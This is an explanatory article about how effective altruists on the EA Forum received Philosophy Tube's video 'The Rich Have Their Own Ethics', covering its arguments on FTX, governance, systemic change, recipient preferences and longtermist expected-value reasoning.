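# How effective altruists responded to Philosophy Tube's video on effective altruism

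## What the video argued and how the EA Forum first received it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on them. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord built on Peter Singer's earlier argument that people in rich countries should give far more to people in extreme poverty. Most of the movement's money and working time goes to global health and poverty, animal welfare, and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruists debate all this in public, mainly on the EA Forum, a website where readers vote and comment on posts.

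Critics of the movement often bring up two of its ideas. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill argued for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for a general audience, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers existential risks in more detail.

Sam Bankman-Fried was connected to both ideas. As a student he heard about earning to give from MacAskill, went into finance and then cryptocurrency, and in 2019 co-founded the exchange FTX, which made him a billionaire and one of EA's largest donors. In 2022 his philanthropic FTX Future Fund committed more than $100 million, much of it to longtermist projects. That November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading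 firm, Alameda Research. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. By February 2023, effective altruists had been reading hostile press about themselves for three months. Bankman-Fried was still awaiting trial, and a jury convicted him of fraud that November.

Abigail Thorn is an English YouTuber whose channel, Philosophy Tube, explains philosophy from a left-wing perspective, with costumes, elaborate lighting and short theatrical scenes. The channel had about 1.3 million subscribers. In *The Rich Have Their Own Ethics*, released on YouTube on 24 February 2023, Thorn (2023) addressed both EA and the FTX collapse. The 42-minute video has a short introduction and four chapters, each titled with a question.

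### The four chapters

"What is Effective Altruism?" takes about five minutes and is mostly exposition. Thorn makes the sort of comparison effective altruists ask donors to make, between a fundraiser for a trans healthcare charity and a donation to a charity that distributes medicine against trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. She mentions that Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's book, and she tells viewers they are not so different from the typical effective altruist.

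The next eight minutes are about Bankman-Fried. Thorn mainly argues that the movement's leaders did not listen to critics or to what was going on in their own community. She does not hold EA's philosophy directly responsible for the collapse, though late in the video she suggests that the movement's desire for influence made it easy for someone like him to exploit.

Thorn spends the most time on longtermism, about fifteen minutes. She prefers *The Precipice* to *What We Owe the Future*, which she thinks treats AI risk thinly and barely discusses reproductive rights. Her philosophical objection is to relying on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To show where that can lead, she acts out Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to oblige you to do something absurd. According to an early viewer's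 summary, she also makes two other arguments. The first is that morality concerns how people deal with each other, so it cannot be about effects on future people, who do not exist. The second is that a malicious AI could not spread unchecked through the internet, because complex programs need special hardware that people can turn off.

The last chapter, "How Do We Change the World?", is about systemic change, which means changing laws, institutions or economic structures rather than relieving their effects case by case. Thorn connects EA with a nineteenth-century idea of philanthropy, in which people get rich and then give money away to avoid criticism of how they made it. Her example is MrBeast, a YouTuber who had recently paid for operations to restore the sight of 1,000 people. She does not quite call him an effective altruist, and she imagines an effective altruist replying that 1,000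 people who can now see are surely worth celebrating. She objects that neither MrBeast nor this effective altruist goes on to ask how to change the world. The results of systemic change usually can't be measured in advance, so people are less likely to choose it if they have a measurability bias, a tendency to favour work whose results are easy to measure over work that may do more good.

Thorn argues that EA relies on business clout where it can't measure results, and she thinks this explains why Westerners lead so many of the charities that EA rates most highly. Tobias Häberli's *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"* (2023), posted on the Forum within a day of the video's release, quotes the line that sums up this part of her case: MacAskill and Ord write a lot about progress, but "say almost nothing about who gets to define those concepts".

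Thorn ends the video by leaving viewers to decide whether to work within existing structures or overthrow them. She says she would never tell anyone whether to join the movement, and that her job is to explain the theory and why people believe it.

### From the reading list to the first threads

Forum users were worrying about the video two months before it came out. On 29 December 2022, Heather A. Cam started a thread called "Possible upcoming LeftTube video about EA" ("LeftTube" is a nickname for left-wing YouTube channels). The thread drew six comments, according to the EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruism* index page.

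Thorn had published her reading list, and to one commenter it looked fair on a simple count of positive and negative items. Much of the positive reading was also much longer. But few of the items were primary sources, so Thorn would learn about most of the people and events from secondary accounts, which were mostly negative and, in the commenter's view, often misleading. Readers can usually check such accounts against published replies, but effective altruists had published hardly any outside blogs and the Forum, and Thorn seemed to be reading only academic work, magazines and newspapers. The commenter expected her video to repeat many of its sources' flaws, however balanced she tried to be. This was partly a criticism of EA, because an outside researcher was unlikely to find replies that appeared only on the movement's own sites.

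The first commenter to report having seen the video was less worried. They had watched it on Nebula, a subscription streaming service where Thorn's videos appear early, and called it reasonably even-handed and unusually truth-seeking for something made mainly as entertainment. Thorn had read both longtermist books as well as Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics. The commenter thought some of her points, including the one about measurability bias, were valid but not new, and others, such as those about future people and AI hardware, were hand-wavy or shallow.

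Longer responses came quickly once the video was on YouTube. Jessica Wen, co-director of High Impact Engineers, an EA group for engineers, posted a summary and commentary in a personal capacity before Häberli published a response in the early hours of 25 February. Wen recommended the video and found its criticisms fair. Its picture of EA seemed slightly simplistic to Wen, who did not expect much more from 40 minutes on a large movement more than a decade old. Häberli began by calling the video a good-faith criticism and generally well researched, and found its account of earning to give surprisingly accurate, since the media often get that idea wrong. But most of Häberli's post covers points of confusion or disagreement.

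Two other posts did little more than link to the video. One poster had expected Thorn to be more sceptical, and the eleven comments on that post include both the most and the least favourable verdicts in the discussion. One commenter counted the video among the better recent criticisms of EA. Another thought it started well but fizzled out after 35 minutes, and that its mixture of politics and witty tangents lacked the moral seriousness the channel claims. A third called it a mixed bag and, on balance, not a very good contribution to the debate. Someone also linked to an automatic transcript of more than 6,500 words so readers could check what Thorn had said.

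Across all these threads, about ten people gave an overall verdict, and roughly eight were favourable. This sample is small and self-selected, and one person may be counted twice because copies of some threads lack usernames. In the EA Forum index, Häberli's post has 36 points and nine comments. By comparison, "Doing EA Better", a long pseudonymous critique posted the month before, has 384 comments, and an October 2022 thread about physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's YouTube critique of longtermism has 21. Most Forum users seem not to have responded to Thorn's video. MacAskill, Ord and the EA organisations appear not to have responded either.

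Commenters who called the video "fair" seem to have judged it relative to their expectations. The commenter who ranked it among the better recent criticisms advised readers to adjust their expectations first, because this was a left-wing critic's YouTube video for people who mostly did not know EA. Others wrote that they were pleasantly surprised, which suggests they had expected worse. Such praise is good evidence that Thorn treated her subject more decently than these viewers had feared, but much weaker evidence that they found her arguments sound. Several of them went on to dispute the arguments one by one.

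Some commenters in the threads also criticized the movement. One went further than Thorn had, arguing that EA jumps from Bentham and Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, straight to Singer and Derek Parfit, and ignores the twentieth-century philosophers who questioned whether reason is as neutral as it looks. This commenter advised anyone thinking of joining to first spend a year or more reading what came after utilitarianism. A defender of EA, who had considered existentialism and post-structuralism and thought them false, replied that many effective altruists know the alternatives well, and that advocates of these ideas needed to explain how they would help anyone choose between causes. The critic's side did not really do so. But a third participant made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss: the rationalists, an online subculture that overlaps heavily with EA, tend not to engage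 seriously with philosophical ideas until someone has translated them into rationalist jargon.

### Complaints about framing and omissions

The commenter who called the video a mixed bag made most of the complaints about its framing. The first was that the title, "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics", seemed needlessly provocative because most effective altruists are not rich. The title is indeed wrong about most members, though it fits Bankman-Fried and the movement's other very large donors well enough. It does not seem to have hurt the video's reception on the Forum much. Another user expected the obvious line of attack after reading the title, but still found the video fair.

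The same commenter considered the remark about Musk "fake controversy" and thought he barely matters to EA, if at all. Musk did publicly recommend MacAskill's book, so the remark is accurate. But its implication is questionable, because authors don't choose who praises their books, and one endorsement reveals little about the people who already agreed with the book.

The commenter thought Thorn came dangerously close to implying that EA opposes LGBT activism when she contrasted trans healthcare with trachoma. They pointed out that around 20% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, a poll of the community, were not straight. This is evidence against hostility, but the contrast also raises the question of whether EA's way of comparing charities would steer money away from a cause like trans healthcare. It quite possibly would, and the commenter conceded that LGBT issues are arguably neglected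 in the movement.

The commenter also complained that nearly a third of the video went to longtermism and the FTX scandal. By Thorn's chapter times, the share is more than half, about 23 minutes of 42. That includes a little over two minutes on the movement's lack of internal democracy, a passage the same commenter singled out for praise.

One commenter who liked the video made a milder objection, that Thorn kept returning to earning to give when EA had mostly stopped promoting it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had written in 2015 that it expected the right share of people earning to give to be under 20%. Another commenter found that date depressing, because they knew many people who had come to EA after 2015 and had still heard mainly about earning to give, often from other effective altruists. If that experience was at all common, Thorn's emphasis was less out of date than 80,000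 Hours' advice suggests.

The most common complaint about omissions was that Thorn hardly mentioned animal welfare, one of EA's main cause areas. At least three people raised it, two of whom otherwise liked the video. The person who posted the link conceded that poverty and longtermism fitted better with a story about crypto and clout. Still, the omission affects her argument, because much of the movement's animal work consists of pressing companies and governments to change how they treat farm animals, which is closer to systemic change than handing out medicine is. A viewer of the last chapter would not learn that this work exists.

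That last chapter divided people more than any other. Wen thought it was the most important part of the video and the most worth watching. A commenter who agreed that the video was fair found the chapter the least interesting part, because Forum readers had seen the argument before and Thorn never discussed what the people existing charities help now would lose through systemic change. The viewer who complained of a fizzle wished Thorn had discussed one or two topics with an effective altruist and included the conversation in the video.

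Thorn's refusal to give a verdict also got a mixed response. Some took it as proof of good faith. The commenter who had called the video a mixed bag did not believe she was withholding judgment, because so much of the video presents effective altruists as conservative capitalists and techno-utopians. This commenter feared that the video would deepen the misunderstanding between EA and the left, even though over 70% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Another commenter thought Thorn had been too timid. This person wrote that people don't have to choose between working within the system and overthrowing it, and that they should get rid of oppressive structures as soon as they can and use whatever structures exist to reduce suffering in the meantime.

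## Criticisms they accepted: leadership, FTX and who decides

Commenters agreed with Thorn most readily about the people who run EA. She said its leaders didn't listen, including to effective altruists who had raised the alarm about crypto, and had since done little to make their organisations more open or democratic. These are criticisms of governance, meaning who leads and funds EA's own organisations and who holds them to account.

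The commenter who ranked the video among the better recent criticisms thought these were its best points. Even the commenter who called it a mixed bag wrote that effective altruists don't discuss the movement's lack of internal democracy nearly enough. Wen saw some truth in the charge but doubted that inattentive leaders were the only cause of the recent scandals. Nobody in these threads seems to have defended the leaders' record.

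### Cremer and Kemp's warnings

Thorn drew on Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers who had criticised their own field. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the field's existing methods were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. It called for more precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk, and more attention to the dangers of taking exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe.

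They mainly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that this approach relies on theories such as utilitarianism and longtermism, so it defines existential risk by a view of what is valuable that most people do not hold. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from any one theory of why that would be bad.

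In her Forum post about the paper, Cremer also proposed that EA break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, publish how it makes funding decisions, and give ordinary members some control over where the money goes.

Cremer wrote that it was the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had ever worked on. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether EA funders would then refuse to support them and their institutions. She did not say they had actually lost funding. A sympathetic Forum user later recalled critics calling the paper too broad and too narrow, and too harsh and not direct enough. Another user blamed some of the hostility on Torres, who this user thought was a co-author, though the published paper names only Cremer and Kemp.

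Some readers accepted the argument. One concluded that the field should concentrate on problems that are priorities under many worldviews, but judged that AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change nearly all passed this test. That view accepts Cremer and Kemp's principle but leaves the field's priorities almost unchanged.

A month before the video, Vox published Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Cremer recalled that disagreeing with EA's core assumptions had become exhausting by 2021, and complained that effective altruists had not adopted her suggested reforms. Her opponents on the Forum reasonably objected to one of these reforms because the EA community does not own its donors' money. In an earlier discussion of FTX, one user had asked what the community was supposed to do, other than refuse the donations, if Bankman-Fried insisted on giving in his own way.

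Another user in that discussion pointed out that FTX was not an EA organisation, so the way EA charities govern themselves can't explain why the exchange failed. This seems right about the fraud, but it doesn't address the complaint that the movement tied its money and reputation to Bankman-Fried without enough scrutiny.

It is harder to say how much the leaders could have learned by listening. In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, MacAskill described an early dispute at Alameda. A group of staff told Bankman-Fried they would leave unless he did, and some called him reckless and uninterested in management. MacAskill did not take sides. By 2021 the former employees he knew seemed to think that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured, and one kept most of his life savings on FTX. MacAskill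 has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is accurate, the warnings had become much weaker by the time the big donations began.

### Who defines progress

Thorn also complained that MacAskill and Ord rarely ask who counts as an expert, who decides what counts as evidence, or whose vision of the future is heard. Häberli largely agreed in *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, and would have liked a chapter on the problem in *What We Owe the Future*. Wen wanted to go further than Thorn, writing that charity evaluations often stop after the quantitative analysis, and that effective altruists treat interviews and ethnography as inferior evidence even though they could help with what the numbers miss. Someone else listed several places where people in the movement had already discussed the problem, but suggested that Ord and MacAskill might be at fault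 for not giving that debate more attention.

Häberli partly answered this criticism by arguing that most longtermists work on preventing existential catastrophes, not on designing an ideal society. If they succeed, there will still be a future for anyone to shape, so people who want very different futures can work together now. Ord's *The Precipice* also proposes a "long reflection", a period after humanity has made itself safe in which people would think carefully about what kind of future they want before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill doubts this will ever happen but treats it as an ideal to approximate.

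The reply works best for extinction, because almost every vision of the future requires people to be alive. It works less well for the other half of the usual definition of existential risk, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because people have to decide which prospects matter before they can say humanity has lost them. Häberli was unsure about this too, and admitted in a footnote that moral assumptions might enter the work unnoticed.

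The long reflection also comes later, while somebody has to choose today which risks to work on and how much money to leave for everything else. A few funders make much of that choice. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) examines the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and EA's dominant grantmaker. Nearly $490 million of about $840 million went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, takes this as evidence that EA mostly funds its own subculture. The totals show how much depends on one organisation's judgment, even if EA promises to consult humanity later, but they can't establish Jacobin's claim or show that the priorities are wrong.

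### The better book

Several people shared Thorn's view of the two longtermist books. Häberli called the treatment of AI risk in *What We Owe the Future* "pretty thin", especially given how much the subject matters to people who work on existential risk. Wen thought *The Precipice* was more detailed and persuasive and covered more points of view, but was also drier and harder to read.

Effective altruists could easily concede this point, because someone can prefer Ord's book and remain a convinced longtermist. A complaint that MacAskill wrote too little about AI risk may come from wanting the movement to spend more on it. MacAskill himself has since focused more on AI. In 2024 he was researching how to govern a world with very advanced AI, and in a later interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he ranked AI first among the major threats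 to humanity, ahead of pandemics and nuclear war.

### Earning to give and FTX

Viewers disagreed about what Thorn was saying about FTX. Wen thought she was insinuating that earning to give is a bad strategy because it leads to disasters like Bankman-Fried's, and objected that 80,000 Hours explicitly tells people not to take harmful jobs, even if they expect the good to outweigh the harm. The commenter who liked the governance points thought she was suggesting only that EA's wish for influence may have made it an "easy mark" for bad actors in crypto. This second reading fits the video better.

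Wen's objection is sound, but the advice only helps with harm that people can foresee. Leading investors backed FTX, and few people who knew Bankman-Fried would have said in 2019 that he was taking a harmful job.

Official advice also doesn't always reach the people it is for. In 2015, 80,000 Hours advised most people against earning to give, which it already thought was more popular among its followers than it ideally would be. According to one commenter, newcomers still heard mainly about earning to give long afterwards. The warning about harmful jobs may have been just as poorly communicated.

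MacAskill still defends earning to give for a minority of people. He told Mounk that nobody should do seriously unethical work to fund donations, and that having introduced Bankman-Fried to EA was a matter of "great shame". He blamed the corrupting effect of power and success, along with Bankman-Fried's arrogance and appetite for risk. He also guessed, without offering data, that people who earn to give abandon altruism less often than people in charity jobs, because they tend to enjoy their work and live comfortably.

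The "easy mark" reading has better evidence, much of it from MacAskill. He told Clearer Thinking that he got back in touch with Bankman-Fried in early 2021, after news of the fortune came out, to ask whether he still planned to give it away. A year later he became an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, and he cited Bankman-Fried on podcasts as a success story for earning to give. He worried at first about a crypto billionaire becoming the public face of EA, but he stopped worrying because the press coverage was so flattering. This suggests that a very large donor could win the movement's trust without much checking. It does not show that MacAskill knew about the fraud, and he says he did not.

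### What the organisations changed

If effective altruists accepted the governance criticism, their organisations should have behaved differently afterwards. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and several other projects, hired a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. Effective Ventures said the firm had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, but did not publish the full findings. It also agreed to return its FTX donations.

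The investigation covered only one charity. In 2024, Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's US board over disagreements about FTX, called for an outside investigation of the whole community's mistakes, with public results. Nobody seems to have carried one out.

MacAskill could not say much in public until the law firm had finished, because he sat on the charity's board. In April 2024, he told Clearer Thinking that he had drawn two lessons. One was to rely less on judgments of character and more on boards, oversight and incentives, since many fraudsters had looked like admirable people. The other was to give up "EA exceptionalism", the assumption that people who donate a lot and don't eat meat must also have unusual integrity. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, thought he gave character too little weight. MacAskill agreed that some personalities probably carry several times the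 normal risk, but doubted that anyone could measure it well. These lessons answer part of Cremer's case, but she had also asked for members to have a say over money, which a better board would not necessarily give them.

The organisations did become more professional. Effective Ventures appointed interim chief executives. Kagan explained on the Forum that these executives would answer for charity-wide matters such as the legal response, while project leads would answer for mistakes in their own projects. New trustees replaced Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel on the UK board. According to the announcement, the departing trustees had wanted to leave a year earlier but stayed to help the charity through the crisis. The charity also began turning its projects into separate organisations.

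Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* describes a search that considered hundreds of candidates and used dozens of blinded work tests. This process was more careful than choosing a friend of the founders, though Robinson already ran Effective Ventures' US arm and had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff page *Zachary Robinson* still listed him as head of both CEA and the charity that sponsors it. Robinson has written that many EA organisations went too far in hiring for shared values, and that he wants them to value expertise more.

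Members gained no comparable power. In the comments on *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, a 2024 statement of the Centre for Effective Altruism's direction, one person compared members to parishioners whom a church exists to serve, and thought CEA should change its name if it would not serve them. Someone replied that it is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not for effective altruists. Members don't elect CEA's leaders or control the large funders' grants. Nobody has broken up the big funding bodies either, as Coefficient Giving's dominance shows. This has not stopped people from taking part. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

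CEA has also had trouble responding to complaints from its own staff. Robinson apologised publicly to a woman whose sexual assault a colleague had described in a document he gave to human resources in 2024. Several staff members failed to act on it, and CEA began an investigation only after she approached its legal team in August 2025. Robinson called these serious mistakes and admitted that she should not have had to push for action herself. His apology is franker than those of most organisations, but the failure resembles the one Thorn described, in which leaders miss what is happening in their own community.

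### The Ellison dispute

The most public test came in September 2026, when Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Manifund, a small charity that matches donors with projects, had hired Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda, who had pleaded guilty to fraud and left prison in January. "Carol" was Ellison, who had been publishing and helping users under that name for two months. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that he believed in redemption, felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund for its early support, and valued Ellison's skills. She had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He apologised for the pseudonym but still thought it had been the right decision.

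Critics replied within hours. One called the hire terrible judgment that would damage other EA organisations, and another asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, reported that the FTX estate was suing Manifund and its sister company at the time for at least $1,508,000, in a case that began over a grant from the Future Fund. Austin Chen replied on the Forum that Manifund had already passed most of the $500,000 grant on to charities and had offered to return the rest. He set up a public poll on what to do and said he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case.

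Robinson wrote that the community had trusted people "too easily and too fast" before FTX collapsed, and that Manifund risked repeating the mistake. He believed in second chances, but not in a quick move from prison for financial crime to a job with influence over charitable money. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at CEA events. Chen called this entirely reasonable, but Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that Chen feared the affair might be "lights out" for Manifund.

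An EA leader had now criticised another EA organisation openly and quickly, despite some harm to it, which is much of what the movement's critics had wanted before FTX fell. But he could do so only after the hire. Donors had not known for two months who "Carol" was. Robinson himself wrote that nobody runs EA, and no shared body existed to review the decision or hear an appeal against CEA's response.

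Some people still want such a body. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022 might be coming back, and asked for somewhere to report conduct that could harm the wider community. Chen replied that there should be a kind of court to judge allegations, and that CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about people in EA, did not try to be one.

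## Criticisms they rejected: global health work and longtermist arguments

Forum users resisted Thorn's criticisms of what EA funds and how it reasons about the future much more than her criticisms of the people who run it. They usually accepted part of her argument and offered evidence she had overlooked, though some of that evidence also supports her case.

### Measurability bias and systemic change

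In a passage that Häberli quotes, Thorn complains that EA favours small, short-term projects that don't address the root causes of a problem, and that some of these projects either don't last or cause harm later. She blames measurability bias. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) makes a harsher version of the charge. She argues that EA reinforces the status quo because it rarely recommends social change, and that this partly explains why it attracts so much money.

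Several commenters partly agreed with the criticism. One thought it had some validity but was not fully convincing, and linked to a 2015 article called "Effective altruists love systemic change". Wen accepted that MacAskill sets the problem aside, but noted that Thorn credits Peter Singer with discussing it, which weakens the complaint as one about EA philosophers in general.

Häberli answered that in 2019 only 28–32% of the most engaged effective altruists were clearly doing short-term, easily measured work, though about 70% of the money went to near-term work. These numbers match the tables in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which warns that they are extremely rough. Of about $416 million a year, 44% went to global health, 13% to farm animals, 8% to near-term US policy and 5% to scientific research. Among the people, 6% worked on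 global poverty, 10% on animal welfare and 12% on other near-term problems such as mental health. These add up to 28%, or 32% with the 4% in an "other" category.

Häberli thought Thorn might be describing an earlier stage of the movement. That is plausible by headcount, but her description still fitted fairly well by money in 2019. Neither total measures exactly what she was criticising. US policy and scientific research are near-term, but their results are not especially easy to measure. Many of the people outside the 28% were not changing any system either, since 37% of the total worked on movement building, rationality or comparing causes.

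The same article contains a more damaging comparison. In a 2020 survey, the median EA leader wanted 10% of resources to go to "broad longtermist" work, which includes improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours guessed that the real share was 1%, and knew of no EA donor who gave such work more than $1 million a year. Of the categories in the article's tables, this is probably the closest to Thorn's idea of systemic change, and the movement was neglecting it by its own leaders' standards.

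The balance of money has shifted since, but not very far. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates that EA-aligned organisations directed about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks (up from about 20% a year earlier), 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. For Coefficient Giving, Moore estimates 50% for catastrophic risks and 35% for global health. Jacobin's figures give a smaller health share for the same funder, but from a smaller total, so the two sources are evidently counting different things.

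Häberli also objected that much global health money supports large-scale policy work, and gave two examples. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) helps governments restrict lead in paint and helps manufacturers replace it. According to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026), seven countries have adopted such rules with its support. In Pakistan, the market share of brands selling oil-based lead paint for home use fell from about 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. In Malawi, the share of brands using lead-based ingredients fell from 89% to 4%, although brands with 48% of the market still exceeded the recommended limit because of contamination. The second example, RESET Alcohol, is a group of six organisations working to reduce the harm from heavy drinking in poorer countries. In 2021, GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose recommendations guide much of EA's health giving, recommended $15 million for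 it over three years. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $10 million over two.

LEEP is a good counterexample to the claim that EA only treats symptoms, because a law that takes lead out of paint protects children whose parents have never heard of the charity. It is a weaker answer to the charge of measurability bias. LEEP found a systemic change whose results it could measure by testing tins of paint, and most of the changes the left cares about, such as those to land ownership, trade or labour law, are much harder to test. LEEP also spent only $4.9 million in 2025, when GiveWell moved about $490 million, so two examples of this size can't show that "a lot" of the health money goes to policy.

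Häberli's argument about harm was stronger. Thorn claimed that some EA projects have bad long-term effects, but her source only describes how this could happen and gives no example.

### The people who die in the meantime

The commenter who wanted Thorn to discuss what charities' current beneficiaries would lose through systemic change gave examples. If donors moved their money from existing charities to political reform, people would die of diseases those charities would have prevented, and others would go without mental healthcare. The commenter thought that this might be the right choice if the reform eventually saved more people, but that anyone recommending it should say how many people would die and why the reform would be worth those deaths.

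This is a fair demand of someone who wants to redirect money, and Thorn doesn't meet it. But it also applies to donors who pay for mosquito nets year after year, because people die when a bad system is left in place. In an invented example, $1 million could either save 200 lives through a health charity or buy a 1% chance of a reform that would save 50,000. The reform has the higher expected value, 500 lives, but there is a 99% chance that the money achieves nothing and the 200 people die.

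Someone who prefers the reform on these grounds is betting on a small chance of a large payoff. Thorn attacks that kind of reasoning when she discusses longtermism, but the commenters didn't press her on this. She could reply that reform is a matter of justice, whatever its expected value, or that a 1% chance is a reasonable bet, unlike one in a trillion.

### Kalulu's claim

Late in the video, Thorn quotes Anthony Kalulu, who runs a small farming charity in Busoga, a very poor region of Uganda. Kalulu had written that there was "no chance" a random person in abject poverty, if asked, would say an EA-supported charity had affected their life more than traditional aid agencies had. Thorn added that EA's leaders don't really want to talk about this. One viewer, who liked the video overall, called this a particularly poor criticism.

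Forum users at least had discussed Kalulu's article. Sevilla (2022) had posted it two months earlier, in *Effective altruism is worse than traditional philanthropy*, and most of the replies were critical. One commenter estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, deworming programmes and GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash, had together only ever handled $1–2 billion. That comes to about $2–4 for each person in extreme poverty. Rich countries' governments give more than $150 billion in aid every year. Kalulu's prediction is therefore very likely true of a random poor person, and it would still be true if EA charities did ten times as much good per dollar as traditional agencies.

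Others pointed to GiveDirectly, arguing that someone who had received $1,000 from it would certainly say that the money had changed their life. This refutes the "no chance" claim for the people GiveDirectly reaches, but most poor people have never received anything from it.

Most people also would not notice the work that GiveWell ranks higher than cash. Imagine that a charity gives nets to 1,000 children, five of whom would otherwise have died of malaria. All the families know they received a net, but none knows that its child was one of the five. Another commenter on Sevilla's post wrote that the same is true of deworming and of adding nutrients to food, which people may not even notice they are eating. Asking people which charity helped them most will favour charities that hand over something visible, whatever their real effects.

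Asking people what they want is more useful. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) describes a GiveWell-funded survey of about 2,000 people from poor households in Ghana and Kenya. In one experiment, interviewers asked respondents to choose between two programmes for their community. One would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five very poor families. The other would save five children and give $1,000 each to a larger number of families, which the interviewers varied. Across several methods, respondents valued preventing a young child's death at $38,000 to $115,000, while GiveWell's staff had been using a median of $14,000.

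If these answers are reliable, recipients would put even more money into preventing deaths than GiveWell did. But about 38% of respondents chose to save the extra child however much cash was offered, up to $10 million. GiveWell worries in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* that some people misunderstood small probabilities or gave the answer that sounded kindest. It recommended $299,083 for a literature review and trials of better methods.

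Forum users disagreed about how far GiveWell had listened to recipients. One cited the survey to defend GiveWell against the charge of imposing Western values. Karthik Tadepalli replied that this was inaccurate, because GiveWell's 2020 weights gave 60% to donors' views and 10% to an earlier set of staff weights. The remaining 30% went to a standard measure of years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the survey. Tadepalli was right that recipients had not validated the weights, but their answers did have some influence. IDinsight reports that in 2019 GiveWell raised the value it placed on saving lives partly because of them.

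Other surveys suggest that "the poor" don't have one set of preferences to follow. Shapiro, in *Exploring Recipient Preferences and Allocation Mechanisms in the Distribution of Development Aid*, measured how much likely recipients valued 14 common anti-poverty programmes, and found that their valuations of the same programme varied widely. *Intrahousehold preferences for humanitarian assistance* (2026) found that displaced people in Sudan chose cash more often than any other single form of aid, yet about half wanted goods or a mixture. Women who controlled how their household used aid were more likely to want cash. None of these surveys included a question about which organisation had helped people most, so they can't directly confirm or refute Kalulu's claim.

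He also writes in the article that every charity EA's evaluators recommended was Western, which is a better point than the one Thorn quotes. Nick Laing, a New Zealander who had lived in northern Uganda for ten years, disputed much of the article in the comments on Sevilla's post but agreed with this point. Laing wrote that evaluators rely on randomised trials and other large studies, which only big charities can afford. A small Ugandan organisation might be excellent and never qualify. This is a specific form of measurability bias, and it explains the Western-led list at least as well as Thorn's "business clout" does.

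### Pascal's mugging with numbers

The argument about Thorn's version of Pascal's mugging was the most technical in the threads. In her story, some ordinary action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the birth of "Super Hitler", who would doom the future. If the future would otherwise contain, say, 1,000 trillion lives, the action is worth 1,000 lives in expectation. If you hesitate, the mugger can promise a future 1,000 times larger, which raises the expected value to a million lives. Anyone who always maximises expected value has to give in, unless they think the promise becomes less likely at least as fast as it grows.

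Häberli replied that longtermists are not dealing with such tiny chances. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, more than 160 billion times one in a trillion. Guarding against a risk that large is no more a case of Pascal's mugging than buying fire insurance is.

A commenter replied that this misses the point, because the tiny probability that worries critics is the probability that the future will be enormous. Much of the argument for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices, depends on multiplying that small probability by an astronomical number of lives.

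In an example with made-up figures, a donor can fund either a health programme that will certainly save 1,000 lives or a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. The largest future in the table contains 10^42 lives, a number Häberli associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Lives the donor counts | Chance of this future if humanity survives | Number of lives | Expected lives saved by the project |
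|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Certain | 8 billion | 8 |
| A long but ordinary future | 1 in 2 | 1 trillion | 500 |
| An enormous future | 1 in 10^20 | 10^42 | 10 trillion |

With only the first two rows, the health programme is ahead by 1,000 lives to 508. Adding the third puts the extinction project ahead by a factor of ten billion, entirely because of a future that almost certainly won't happen. If the donor had put the chance of that future at 1 in 10^38, the third row would have added almost nothing. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish that probability from the one the donor used.

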